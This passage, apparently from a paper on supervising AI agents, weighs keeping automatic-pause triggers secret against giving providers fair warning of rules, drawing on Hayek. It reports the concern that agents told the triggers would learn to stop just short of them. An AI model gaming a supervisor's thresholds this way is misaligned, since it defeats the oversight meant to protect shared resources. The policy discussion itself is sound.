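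Effective supervision also conflicts with fair warning. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told the agents every rule and penalty in advance. Reid and colleagues advise against telling agents what triggers an automatic pause when they are using up a shared resource, because the agents would learn to stop just short of the trigger. But a provider cannot plan around a rule it could not have known, as Hayek expected people to do with general laws. If it loses money under such a rule, it is closer to being someone who depends on another person's will. A supervisor could keep the triggers for short pauses secret, but the rules on fines and on what providers may demand should be public.
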